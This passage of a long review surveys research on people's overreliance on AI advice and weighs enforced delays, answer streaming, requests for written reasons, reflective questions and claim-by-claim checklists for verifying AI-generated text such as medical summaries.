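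Designers would hope for this result, but it comes from comparing good algorithms with bad ones. A radiologist usually works with software that is right most of the time, and she has to find the few cases where it is wrong. Someone can learn that an algorithm is generally reliable without getting better at catching its occasional mistakes.

The wait also helped less with bad algorithms than with good ones, possibly because it had two effects. Suppose thinking during the wait made people follow good algorithms 5 percentage points more often and bad ones 5 points less often, while the slowness made every algorithm seem more careful and added 3 points to both. People would then follow good algorithms 8 points more often and bad ones only 2 points less often. However, the bad algorithms' mistakes may have been hard to see, which would produce the same pattern.

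### More time after the advice

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied a delay that begins when the advice is already visible. They describe a person choosing between two answers, such as whether a student will pass or fail a class, with this model:

odds of choosing "pass" = (evidence)^α × (AI's prediction)^β × (prior belief)^γ

Each bracket is a ratio showing how strongly that source favours "pass" over "fail". For a rational person, all three exponents equal 1. Anchoring on the AI means β is greater than 1, so the AI's prediction counts for more than it should.

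Suppose a person has no prior belief about whether the student will pass. The student's record favours failure by 6 to 1, but the AI predicts a pass, and its track record justifies odds of 4 to 1 in favour of that prediction. The rational odds of a pass are 4/6, or 0.67, so she should reject the advice. If β is 1.5, the AI's ratio becomes 4^1.5, or 8, which raises the odds to 8/6, or 1.33, and she follows the wrong advice.

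To see whether time reduces anchoring, the researchers asked 47 online participants to predict students' results from ten facts, such as absences and past failures. Participants first practised on 15 students and learned the correct answers. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases but not of the later ones.

Participants then judged 36 students with the AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on until the time ran out. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction to create an error that participants should have been able to spot. Participants disagreed with these planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The estimated gain was about one percentage point per extra second, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 1.8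 points.

Participants disagreed with only about 10% of the other 28 predictions, however long they had. The extra time therefore helped them reject planted errors without making them disagree more with the other predictions. But seven of those 28 predictions were also wrong because of the AI's own mistakes. Even if every disagreement had fallen on one of these seven, participants would still have followed about 60% of them. More time helped participants catch errors they had the knowledge to see, but did little to help them catch other errors.

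No group in the experiment could work at its own pace, so it compares a short fixed period with a longer one and cannot show whether an enforced wait is better than none. Ten seconds may have been too short for some people, in which case part of the gain came from relieving time pressure. Agreement with the AI is also an indirect measure of anchoring. If a longer look at the student's record had strengthened the evidence for failure from 6:1 to 10:1, the person in the example would have rejected the AI's advice (8/10 is less than 1) while still giving its prediction too much weight.

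A second experiment, with 479 participants, tested whether it helps to give people more time when the AI is least certain. The AI was 60% accurate, and participants saw three useful facts about each student that the AI did not have. Some participants had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high.

| | Correct, all cases | Correct when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low |
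|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds when its confidence was low and 10 when high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same in every group. On the cases in the last column, people who had 25 seconds and saw the AI's wrong prediction did 24 percentage points worse than people who had 25 seconds and no AI. They did only about one point better than people who had 18 seconds with the AI, so the extra time after the advice barely helped.

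Adding the confidence label raised accuracy to 43.8%, still far below unaided accuracy. No group saw the label without the varying times, so the label alone may have caused the whole improvement. Varying the times without explaining why also made participants less likely to follow high-confidence predictions. They did so 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the two groups whose times did not depend on confidence. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that long waits on low-confidence cases made the AI seem worse than it was.

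### When slowness looks like thought

A delay can also change what people think of the AI. If they take the delay as a sign of careful computation, it could make them trust wrong answers more, even though it was meant to make them more critical.

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when the algorithm responded slowly. People took a slow response as a sign of effort from both humans and algorithms. But they thought prediction was difficult for humans and easy for algorithms, which, according to Efendić and colleagues, is why only a human's effort seemed to make a prediction better.

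The Maastricht University article *A system's response time and its psychological consequences* suggests that managers adjust how fast an algorithm responds so that staff trust it more. This might help where staff reject too much good advice, but it would probably also lead them to accept more wrong predictions.

People may expect language models, unlike simple prediction algorithms, to need time to think. Tan and colleagues asked 240 adults in the United States to complete three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, such as inventing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend considering a career change. The first word of each response appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at a fixed pace.

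Participants rated responses delayed by 2 seconds as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those delayed by 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11), although the same model had produced them all. They also found responses more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Ratings of trust and workload did not differ significantly. The experiment had no planted errors, so it is unclear whether longer delays would also have led participants to accept more wrong answers.

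Few people seem to have used the delay to think. Of the 140 who noticed it, 43 took it to mean the AI was thinking or processing, and only five described doing something productive, such as planning their next question. More may have used the time well, because the survey didn't ask how they spent it, only how the delay affected their use of the AI and their opinion of its responses. Still, the contrast with Park's interviews makes sense. Someone waiting for help with a picture can keep looking at it, but a person who has asked a chatbot for a slogan has handed over the work and may see nothing to do until the slogan arrives.

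### Text that appears gradually

Chatbots usually stream their answers word by word, and the pace can affect how good the text seems. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) showed 297 people AI-written text at 160, 600 or 6,000 words per minute. Participants rated quality and comfort highest at 600 words per minute, slightly faster than average reading speed.

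The experiment did not test whether people understood the text better at that pace. Zhou and colleagues describe an older study of computer displays in which comprehension was better at 30 characters per second (about 300 words per minute) than at 15 or 960. A readable pace might therefore help someone follow an argument, but they could still follow it without checking whether it is right.

A natural experiment on a French government website gives much stronger evidence that the way text appears changes people's opinion of it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed votes on compar:IA, where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and choose the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer, which typically appeared in full within 0.3 seconds. New answers typically took 4.3 seconds and appeared as the model wrote them. When a stored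 answer was available, the site chose at random whether to show it or generate a new one.

The researchers found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. Excluding ties, the same texts won 57% of their votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to call the all-at-once version incorrect and 12 points more likely to call it superficial. Many of the questions were trivial, such as the capital of France, and a vote between two chatbots does not show whether anyone would act on the answer. But the wording was identical, so voters were penalising the text for how it appeared. Streaming may therefore make wrong answers more convincing, and showing answers all at once may make people doubt right answers as much as wrong ones.

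Streamed answers did not win more votes when heavy traffic slowed them, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. This fits Chen, Zhu and Zheng's account of earlier experiments by Buell and Norton with simulated travel websites. People valued a service more when they could watch it working, but making them watch for longer did not make them value it even more.

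Each doubling of the time taken by the first exchange with the chatbot reduced the share of visitors who asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from about 22%. Follow-up questions are one way to test an answer, so a slow chatbot could lead users to check its answers less.

### Separating the wait from the thinking

A delay could improve decisions by getting people to think about the case, by breaking up a run of quick answers, or by changing their opinion of the AI. Comparing a delay with no delay cannot separate these explanations. Park's evidence that thinking mattered comes from what participants remembered doing. In the 2021 meal experiment, the message that the AI was processing the image may have made its answer seem more considered.

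The most useful control would be a wait in which people cannot think about the case. One group of radiologists could wait 30 seconds with the mammogram in view. A second group would wait just as long with the image hidden while doing an unrelated task, such as counting backwards. A third would wait with the image in view but know that the AI had already finished and that the pause was for their benefit. A fourth would see the advice immediately. All four groups would need to receive a mix of right and wrong suggestions.

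| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The wait improves reliance discrimination only when the image is visible | Thinking about the case |
| The wait helps just as much when the image is hidden | The pause itself |
| People follow both right and wrong suggestions more when they believe the AI is still working | Slowness makes the AI seem careful |

For a delay after the advice, the researchers could hide the image and leave the suggested category on the screen.

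If the honest explanation for the wait worked as well as the processing message, designers would have no reason to pretend that the AI was busy. Tan and colleagues warn that staged hesitation can make people think a system has done reasoning that it hasn't, and that novices may be the most easily misled.

They also suggest using the wait to ask a question, such as what the user expects the answer to include. This would give people something to do while they wait, but testing it would require another control group that answers the question and then sees the advice immediately. If that group did just as well, the wait would only be adding time.

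## Asking users to give reasons

Asking users for a reason gives them a specific task, while a mandatory wait only gives them time. It also usually leaves a written explanation that someone else can read. Its effect depends partly on which answers need a reason.

### Four kinds of request

Suppose a tool gives 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong. One radiologist accepts them all. Another checks each one, accepts the 80 right ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones. The two radiologists would have to write very different numbers of reasons.

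| What needs a reason | Reasons written by the radiologist who accepts everything | Reasons written by the radiologist who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the AI | 100 | 85 |
| Disagreeing with the AI | 0 | 15 |
| Every decision | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing, but every suggestion comes with a set question | 100 answers | 100 answers |

If users must give reasons only when they disagree, a radiologist who checks the AI's suggestions and rejects 15 of them has to write 15 explanations, while one who accepts everything writes none. Accepting was already easier, so this rule may increase overreliance. It also exposes a radiologist to more blame for wrongly overruling the AI than for accepting a wrong suggestion, because only the first mistake leaves her written reasons in the record.

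Asking users for reasons only when they agree with the AI gives them an incentive to disagree. They might then reject correct suggestions to avoid writing, especially in a yes-or-no task where disagreeing takes one click. Overreliance would fall and underreliance would rise, with no improvement in reliance discrimination.

Requiring a reason for every decision favours neither accepting nor rejecting the AI's suggestion, but it involves the most writing. Agreement may still be easier to justify, because users can reuse the wording of the AI's explanation. A set question, such as which finding would rule out the suggested category, takes about the same effort to answer whether the user agrees or disagrees. If such a question helps, the benefit probably comes from the thinking it prompts.

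### Written reasons for antibiotics

The best evidence that a one-sided request changes behaviour comes from a trial without AI advice. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) studied antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that do not require them, such as influenza and acute bronchitis. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, argues that educating doctors may achieve little if they already know the guidelines.

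The researchers randomly assigned 47 practices, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, some or all of three measures for 18 months. The first was a prompt for a written reason, shown whenever a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections. The reason went into the patient's record, and if the clinician left the box empty, a note that there was no justification went in instead. Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to give a reason. The second measure was on-screen suggestions of alternative treatments, and the third was a monthly email comparing each clinician with the colleagues who had the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing.

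Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2% with the written-reason prompt, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices with none of the measures. The prompt reduced inappropriate prescribing by an estimated 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Suggesting alternatives reduced it by an estimated 5.0 points, which was not statistically significant, but the two estimates are too close to establish that asking for a reason works better than giving information.

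An earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found that none of the three measures significantly affected prescribing for these infections. But prescribing in the pilot fell from 24.7% to 5.2% overall, which left little room for a prompt to reduce it further. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials, found that measures involving accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone.

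The researchers followed the practices in the main trial for a year after the measures ended. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing.

| | When the measures ended | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written reasons | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Comparison with colleagues | 4.8% | 6.3% |

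The written-reasons group's advantage over the control practices shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.2 to 8.8 for this 6.5-point change. Only the group that had received comparisons with colleagues still did significantly better than the control practices. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the on-screen prompts disappeared, whereas the comparisons may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves.

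Eighteen months of giving reasons therefore did not create a lasting habit. The prompt may have worked by reminding clinicians of the guideline or by making inappropriate orders more trouble to place, and either effect would end when the prompt did.

A one-sided request made sense in this trial because the researchers knew in advance which action was nearly always wrong. The designer of an AI tool does not know whether accepting or rejecting a particular suggestion would be a mistake.

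### Officials who overrule a score

Some rules for public officials require an explanation only when they depart from an algorithm's score. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The default for defendants with low or moderate scores was release without a cash payment, and judges who departed from it had to give a reason, although a few words were enough. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the law led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. A requirement that judges can meet with a few words is probably too light to change much.

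Officials can also overrule a wrong score even when doing so takes more effort. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a tool's risk score for each case. For the highest scores, they need a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault made the tool show some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed approval to overrule it. Other information they had about the families may have helped them notice the errors.

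These are older results about simple scores, and neither study compared officials who had to explain disagreement with similar officials who did not. The Allegheny staff might have caught more errors if overruling had been easier. It is plausible but not established that such rules increase overreliance.

### Accountability for the decision

People who expect to explain a decision may think more carefully even if they never have to write anything. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with people doing simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

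In *Automation Bias* (1998), by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Professionals may already be used to answering for their decisions, in which case an experimenter's request would add little. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may feel more accountable to begin with.

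*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability improves thinking. Accountability is most likely to help when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how people reached their decisions. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend a choice they have already committed to.

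Many requests for reasons in AI tools don't meet these conditions. The user has often settled on an answer before being asked for reasons, and if her employer has bought the tool and encourages its use, she can guess which answer will cause less trouble. A radiologist might take the request more seriously if she knew beforehand that a colleague who couldn't see the AI's suggestion would review a random sample of her reasons, including those for agreeing with the AI.

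### Questions about an AI's plan

A set question avoids favouring one answer, but designers have to decide what to ask. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of question. The paper says the 2021 meal experiment asked users why the AI might be wrong, but that experiment did not ask for reasons, so the new study does not follow up an earlier success with this design.

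Some AI tools list the steps they propose to take before producing a document. Users can check this plan to see whether the tool has misunderstood the request. In the experiment, 214 online participants from Britain and the United States reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced beforehand for five writing tasks. Three plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. The plan for analysing product reviews had an unsuitable step, the plan for reorganising council minutes lacked a necessary step, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps.

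For each task, participants rated how ready the AI's work was to use, answered their group's questions, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted a response as overreliance if the participant accepted faulty work in the feedback.

| Group | What participants did before the second rating | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | Clicked a button to proceed | 60 |
| Assumptions | Picked at least one step and identified what the AI might have assumed in proposing it | 45 |
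| What-if | Picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed | 50 |
| Both | Answered the assumptions questions, then the what-if questions | 59 |

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference (corrected p = 0.008) with an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. If about half of the responses were overreliant, the gap would be roughly 19 percentage points. But the assumptions group did not differ significantly from the group that was asked no questions. The abstract's claim that the assumptions questions were the most effective at reducing overreliance is therefore based on their rank among the four groups, not on a clear improvement over asking no questions.

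The assumptions group also gave more accurate feedback than the what-if group across all five tasks, although the effect was smaller (V = 0.12). Underreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the group with no questions. Those differences were not significant, but nothing suggested that the questions made people reject good work.

The analysis has two problems. One is that these tests treated several responses from the same person as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The reported figures show this. The square of Cramér's V is the test statistic divided by the number of observations, so

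10.25 / 0.19² ≈ 284

The two groups had only 95 members, but each person reviewed three faulty plans, which gives 285 responses.

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a model that allows for repeated responses, and its results appear to contradict the others. In this model, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were 0.45 times those in the group with no questions (p = 0.002). The main text does not explain this result.

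The model's outcome may have been reversed by mistake, so that the model predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. It ranks the four groups in the opposite order to the raw accuracy rates, and it associates planted errors with higher accuracy, although raw accuracy was lower on those tasks. If the model is correct as reported, the assumptions questions made feedback less accurate. If the outcome was reversed, they more than halved the odds of inaccurate feedback, which would be much better evidence for them than the simple comparison.

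Overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups. Participants found the assumptions questions less mentally demanding than the combined set, but not significantly less demanding than the what-if questions.

The paper also concludes that users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, but the difference in ratings was not significant. Participants rated the combined set as more helpful than either kind alone, even though it did not significantly reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 other people who had tried both kinds separately. Six preferred the assumptions questions, four preferred the what-if questions and one preferred no questions. As with the SLOW checklist, users' approval was a poor indicator of whether the design worked.

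The interviews suggest how the assumptions questions could help. One participant had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. When the interface asked about assumptions, the participant went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information not in the source material. What-if questions require more imagination, because the user has to work out how changing one step would affect the rest. Many participants instead used them to double-check whether the plan made sense.

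The two kinds of question also differed in how much information they included. For the assumptions questions, participants could choose from answers that GPT-4o had written for each step, or write their own. The what-if questions followed a general template. The assumptions group therefore received extra material about the plan, and reading it might have been enough to help. Comparing this group with one that saw the same assumptions without answering questions would show whether the question itself mattered.

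The combined set did no better, which is puzzling because it contained all the assumptions questions. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the additional questions may have divided people's attention. The assumptions group may also have done well partly by chance.

### Questions without a recommendation

The experiment tested only two kinds of question. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) propose a wider range in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, starting with clinical decisions. The taxonomy draws on Socratic questioning, which guides people to examine their own reasoning instead of giving them an answer. It gives designers questions to choose from, but it is not evidence that the questions improve decisions.

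*Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025), a plan for testing an AI tutor, reproduces an older list of six types of Socratic question. The examples here show how each type might apply to a mammogram.

| Type of question | Example for the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Clarification | What do you mean by an irregular edge? |
| Assumptions | Are you assuming that this area is new? |
| Reasons and evidence | Which feature of the image supports this category? |
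| Viewpoints | How might a colleague argue for a lower category? |
| Consequences | What will happen to the patient if this category is too high? |
| The question itself | Can this image settle the matter, or do you need another one? |

Asking whether the area is new could prompt her to check an earlier mammogram, which might show the answer. Asking about consequences could make her more cautious without helping her see whether the category is right. Questions about evidence the user can check seem more likely to improve reliance discrimination, though nobody appears to have compared all six types.

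Haselager and colleagues (2023) proposed the Reflection Machine, a tool that asks questions instead of recommending a decision. It generates Socratic questions from the data and the user's analysis (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*). If a radiologist entered a high category, for example, it might ask how she accounts for an earlier image in which the same area looked identical.

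Holmberg and colleagues contrast this with designs in which the user answers first and then sees the AI's answer. In those designs, the user still has to make sense of the AI's separate analysis, and her own answer may anchor her as she does so. A question about her analysis starts from what she was already thinking. This is a reasonable argument for asking such questions, but the paper does not test it.

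The questions can also work as hidden advice. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza) describes Reflection Machines as drawing attention to counterarguments. If the tool questions only the decisions it has evidence against, users will learn that a question means they are probably wrong, and may change their answer without thinking. If it argues against every decision, it may lead people to abandon correct ones.

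### When a reason reflects thought

Asking for a reason can affect a decision only while the person can still change that decision. In the antibiotic trial, clinicians who reconsidered when the prompt appeared could cancel the order and write nothing. The written justifications therefore came only from clinicians who went ahead with the order. A hospital that judged the prompt by the quality of these justifications would miss the cases where it worked.

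A user's written reason gives some indication of whether she has thought about the case. Suppose the software suggests a category to a radiologist and gives an irregular edge as the explanation. If she writes "irregular edge", she may have examined the image or copied the explanation. If she writes that the area has not changed in three years, she must have looked at something other than the explanation. The software could make copying harder by hiding its explanation until she has entered her own reason.

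Even a specific and accurate reason can rationalise a choice the radiologist had already made, and her note will look the same as one from a colleague who weighed the evidence first. Asking for the strongest evidence against her answer would make rationalising harder, although she could still name a weak objection and dismiss it. After many prompts, she may have a stock answer ready for either question.

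Researchers could test whether the reasons users write for accepting AI suggestions show any sign that they can tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They could collect reasons for accepting both kinds, remove anything that reveals the correct answer, and ask experienced readers to judge from the text alone which suggestions were wrong. If the readers did no better than chance, a hospital would have little reason to treat the written reasons as evidence that anyone had checked the advice.

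## Checklists for verifying AI output

A doctor who writes down why she accepted a suggested BI-RADS category is explaining one judgment, but a generated summary of a hospital stay may contain 40 separate statements, and it makes little sense to accept or reject them all together. A doctor reviewing the summary can trust one sentence too much and the next too little, so most of her work is finding the sentences that need correcting. A verification checklist has her check the text against its sources, whereas the SLOW checklist had doctors question their own thinking.

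### Why errors in a long text are hard to find

Suppose each of the 40 statements independently has a 98% chance of being right. The chance that all are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so more than half of such summaries would contain an error. If one statement is wrong and the doctor checks five at random, she has a one-in-eight chance of picking it. She is more likely to find five correct statements and trust the rest. Invented references are similarly sparse. In a count of scientific papers with fabricated citations described by Fortune (2026), most of the papers had only one or two among several dozen references.

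The wording of AI output gives little indication of its errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe their audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft medical notes from consultations. Two of them recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. A reader who did not know that the consultation took place by telephone would have no reason to doubt the examination.

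An omission leaves no text in the output for a reader to check. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only five hallucinations, meaning statements that the patient's record does not support. The gap was much smaller in another study it cites, where 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

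### A checklist applied to one summary

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, one generated summary attributed an increase in diabetes medication to "worsening control". According to the record, the patient had simply tolerated the starting dose of metformin, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. The following invented summary contains the same mistake and two others:

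- The doctor raised the metformin dose because of worsening control (source: clinic note).
- The patient's weight fell from 84 kg to 78 kg, a loss of 9% (source: weight chart).
- The doctor should review the dose if the patient's kidney function score falls below 60 (source: a guideline).

The guideline's threshold is actually 45. The summary also leaves out a penicillin allergy that appears in an old hospital letter.

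**Splitting the text into claims** ensures that each claim gets its own check. The first sentence makes two claims, that the dose went up and why. A doctor who remembers that the dose did go up may accept the whole sentence without checking the reason. Splitting doesn't catch errors by itself, and it can't reveal a missing fact.

**Opening each source** catches dead links and invented references. It finds neither here, because all three sources exist, and it will often find neither in reports by strong models. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote research reports with citations. More than 94% of the links in the commercial models' reports worked.

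**Check that the source supports the claim.** The clinic note does not mention worsening control, and the guideline has a different threshold. This check is probably the most valuable one for cited text. Onweller and colleagues found that over 80% of the commercial models' citations led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. These rates are rough because another language model judged the citations and counted uncertain cases as failures. Support also fell as the models searched more. When the maximum number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the support rate dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

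The doctor has to compare the exact figures in the answer with those in the source, not just the topic. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) classifies 59 confirmed errors in AI answers, of which 25 were wrong numerical thresholds and only six were fabricated attributions. The doctor cannot catch a mistake in the source itself this way, such as a clinic note that records the wrong dose.

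**Look for what is missing.** For this item she has to work in the opposite direction, starting from the record. She lists its allergies, current medicines, diagnoses and outstanding tests, then looks for each in the summary, which is how she finds the penicillin allergy. Missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines was the largest group of failures in the audit by Fox and colleagues. This check cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded, and it may miss one outside her categories. She must also decide what a short summary can reasonably omit.

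**Recomputing the figures** catches faulty arithmetic and figures that contradict each other. For example, if a patient's weight fell from 84 kg to 78 kg, the loss should be given as about 7% (6/84). Recomputing can't catch a wrong starting weight, which has to be checked against the patient's weight chart.

### Whether people open the sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when sources are available but checking is voluntary. They gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions with answers attributed to a fictional AI. The researchers had prepared the answers with real AI tools and made half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to real and generally accurate sources, both, or neither.

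| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation improved reliance discrimination by increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers. At baseline, when people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong.

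Each participant had linked sources on four questions, but 189 of the 308 opened none. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Part of this gap may exist because careful people click more. People who opened a source in these cases still answered incorrectly 63% of the time, so a checklist that only required a click would leave most of these mistakes in place.

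Kim's participants took an average of 2.11 minutes on questions where they opened a source, compared with 1.08 minutes when they ignored the links. That extra minute is a lot for a busy clinic. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 clinicians spent 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit reviewing records before they received AI summaries and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterward. If opening a source added as much time for them as it did for Kim's participants, one check would take more than three times the 18 seconds saved.

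Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. Readers could have caught this error by dividing one figure by the other, without opening any source. People could have refuted the answers with inconsistent explanations from the text in front of them, but they still agreed with 69.7% of them, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

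### Items that require an observable act

People often say they check AI output. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), many of the 1,503 respondents to an American survey said they checked, for instance by comparing the output with other online resources. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a model's output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. In Kim's study, which had different participants with little at stake, 61% opened none of the links. A box labelled "I have checked the sources" also relies on self-report, and a user can tick it without checking anything.

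An item is more likely to work if completing it requires something that the user would normally get only by checking.

| A box that anyone can tick | An act that leaves evidence |
|---|---|
| I have read every claim | Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not found |
| The sources support the text | Copy the passage that supports each claim |
| Nothing important is missing | List the allergies, medicines and pending tests in the record, and mark where each appears in the summary |
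| The figures are correct | Enter the original figures and the result of the calculation |

A doctor who has to copy the passage about worsening control from the clinic note will find that there isn't one. She could paste a sentence about metformin without reading it, but a colleague who looked at her entry could see that it did not support the claim.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a teaching protocol for science courses, has students produce a citation audit, an evidence table or a hand calculation, depending on what they are checking. These show that a student did the work, but not that she understood the source. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verification, yet they reported less progress in judging whether output was accurate.

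### Tests and untested advice

No controlled trial in medicine, law, programming or education appears to have compared a claim-by-claim checklist with ordinary review of generated text. The available studies measure only parts of the problem.

Medicine has the most evidence. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. This is good evidence for reviewing drafts, but it does not show whether a checklist would improve the review. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes something closer to a checklist, a form on which physicians recorded accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias. During a two-month pilot in 2024,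 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and completed the form for 356 of them. The project measured the quality of the notes but did not test whether the form helped anyone find errors.

Finding errors can also lead users to reject accurate output. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports that physicians did not answer questions about patients significantly faster when they had access to summaries. Their comments suggest that some disregarded a whole summary after noticing a minor inaccuracy. A claim-by-claim checklist might prevent this by showing them which sentences were accurate, but the study did not test one.

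Fortune reports that a project tracking court cases with AI hallucinations went from recording two or three a month to about five a day within a year. The increase shows a need for better checking but not which kind would help. Research on programming has concentrated on automated reviewers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and Haratian (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, review 492 blocks of AI-generated code. They concluded that the models could help but risked producing faulty reviews, and recommended keeping a human involved. They did not test human reviewers, with or without a checklist.

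Educators and publishers offer plenty of untested advice. A writing textbook from the College of Western Idaho has a checklist that includes comparing a model's facts with primary sources and verifying every citation. Researcher.Life, a company that sells tools to researchers, recommends a five-step check and estimates that it takes 20 to 40 minutes per 1,000 words. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) proposes classroom checks of units, orders of magnitude and agreement with data. It warns that such checks leave less room for undetected errors but don't rule them out.

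### Checks run by software

Software can check a summary much faster than a doctor can. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. Their tool takes 18 to 20 seconds to look for such sentences that a generated summary does not cover. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suggested omissions for each of 25 summaries. On average, 5.6 suggestions per summary were confirmed by at least one clinician, so a doctor would still have to read the suggestions and dismiss many of them. The tool may also miss facts that clinicians have habitually left out of summaries.

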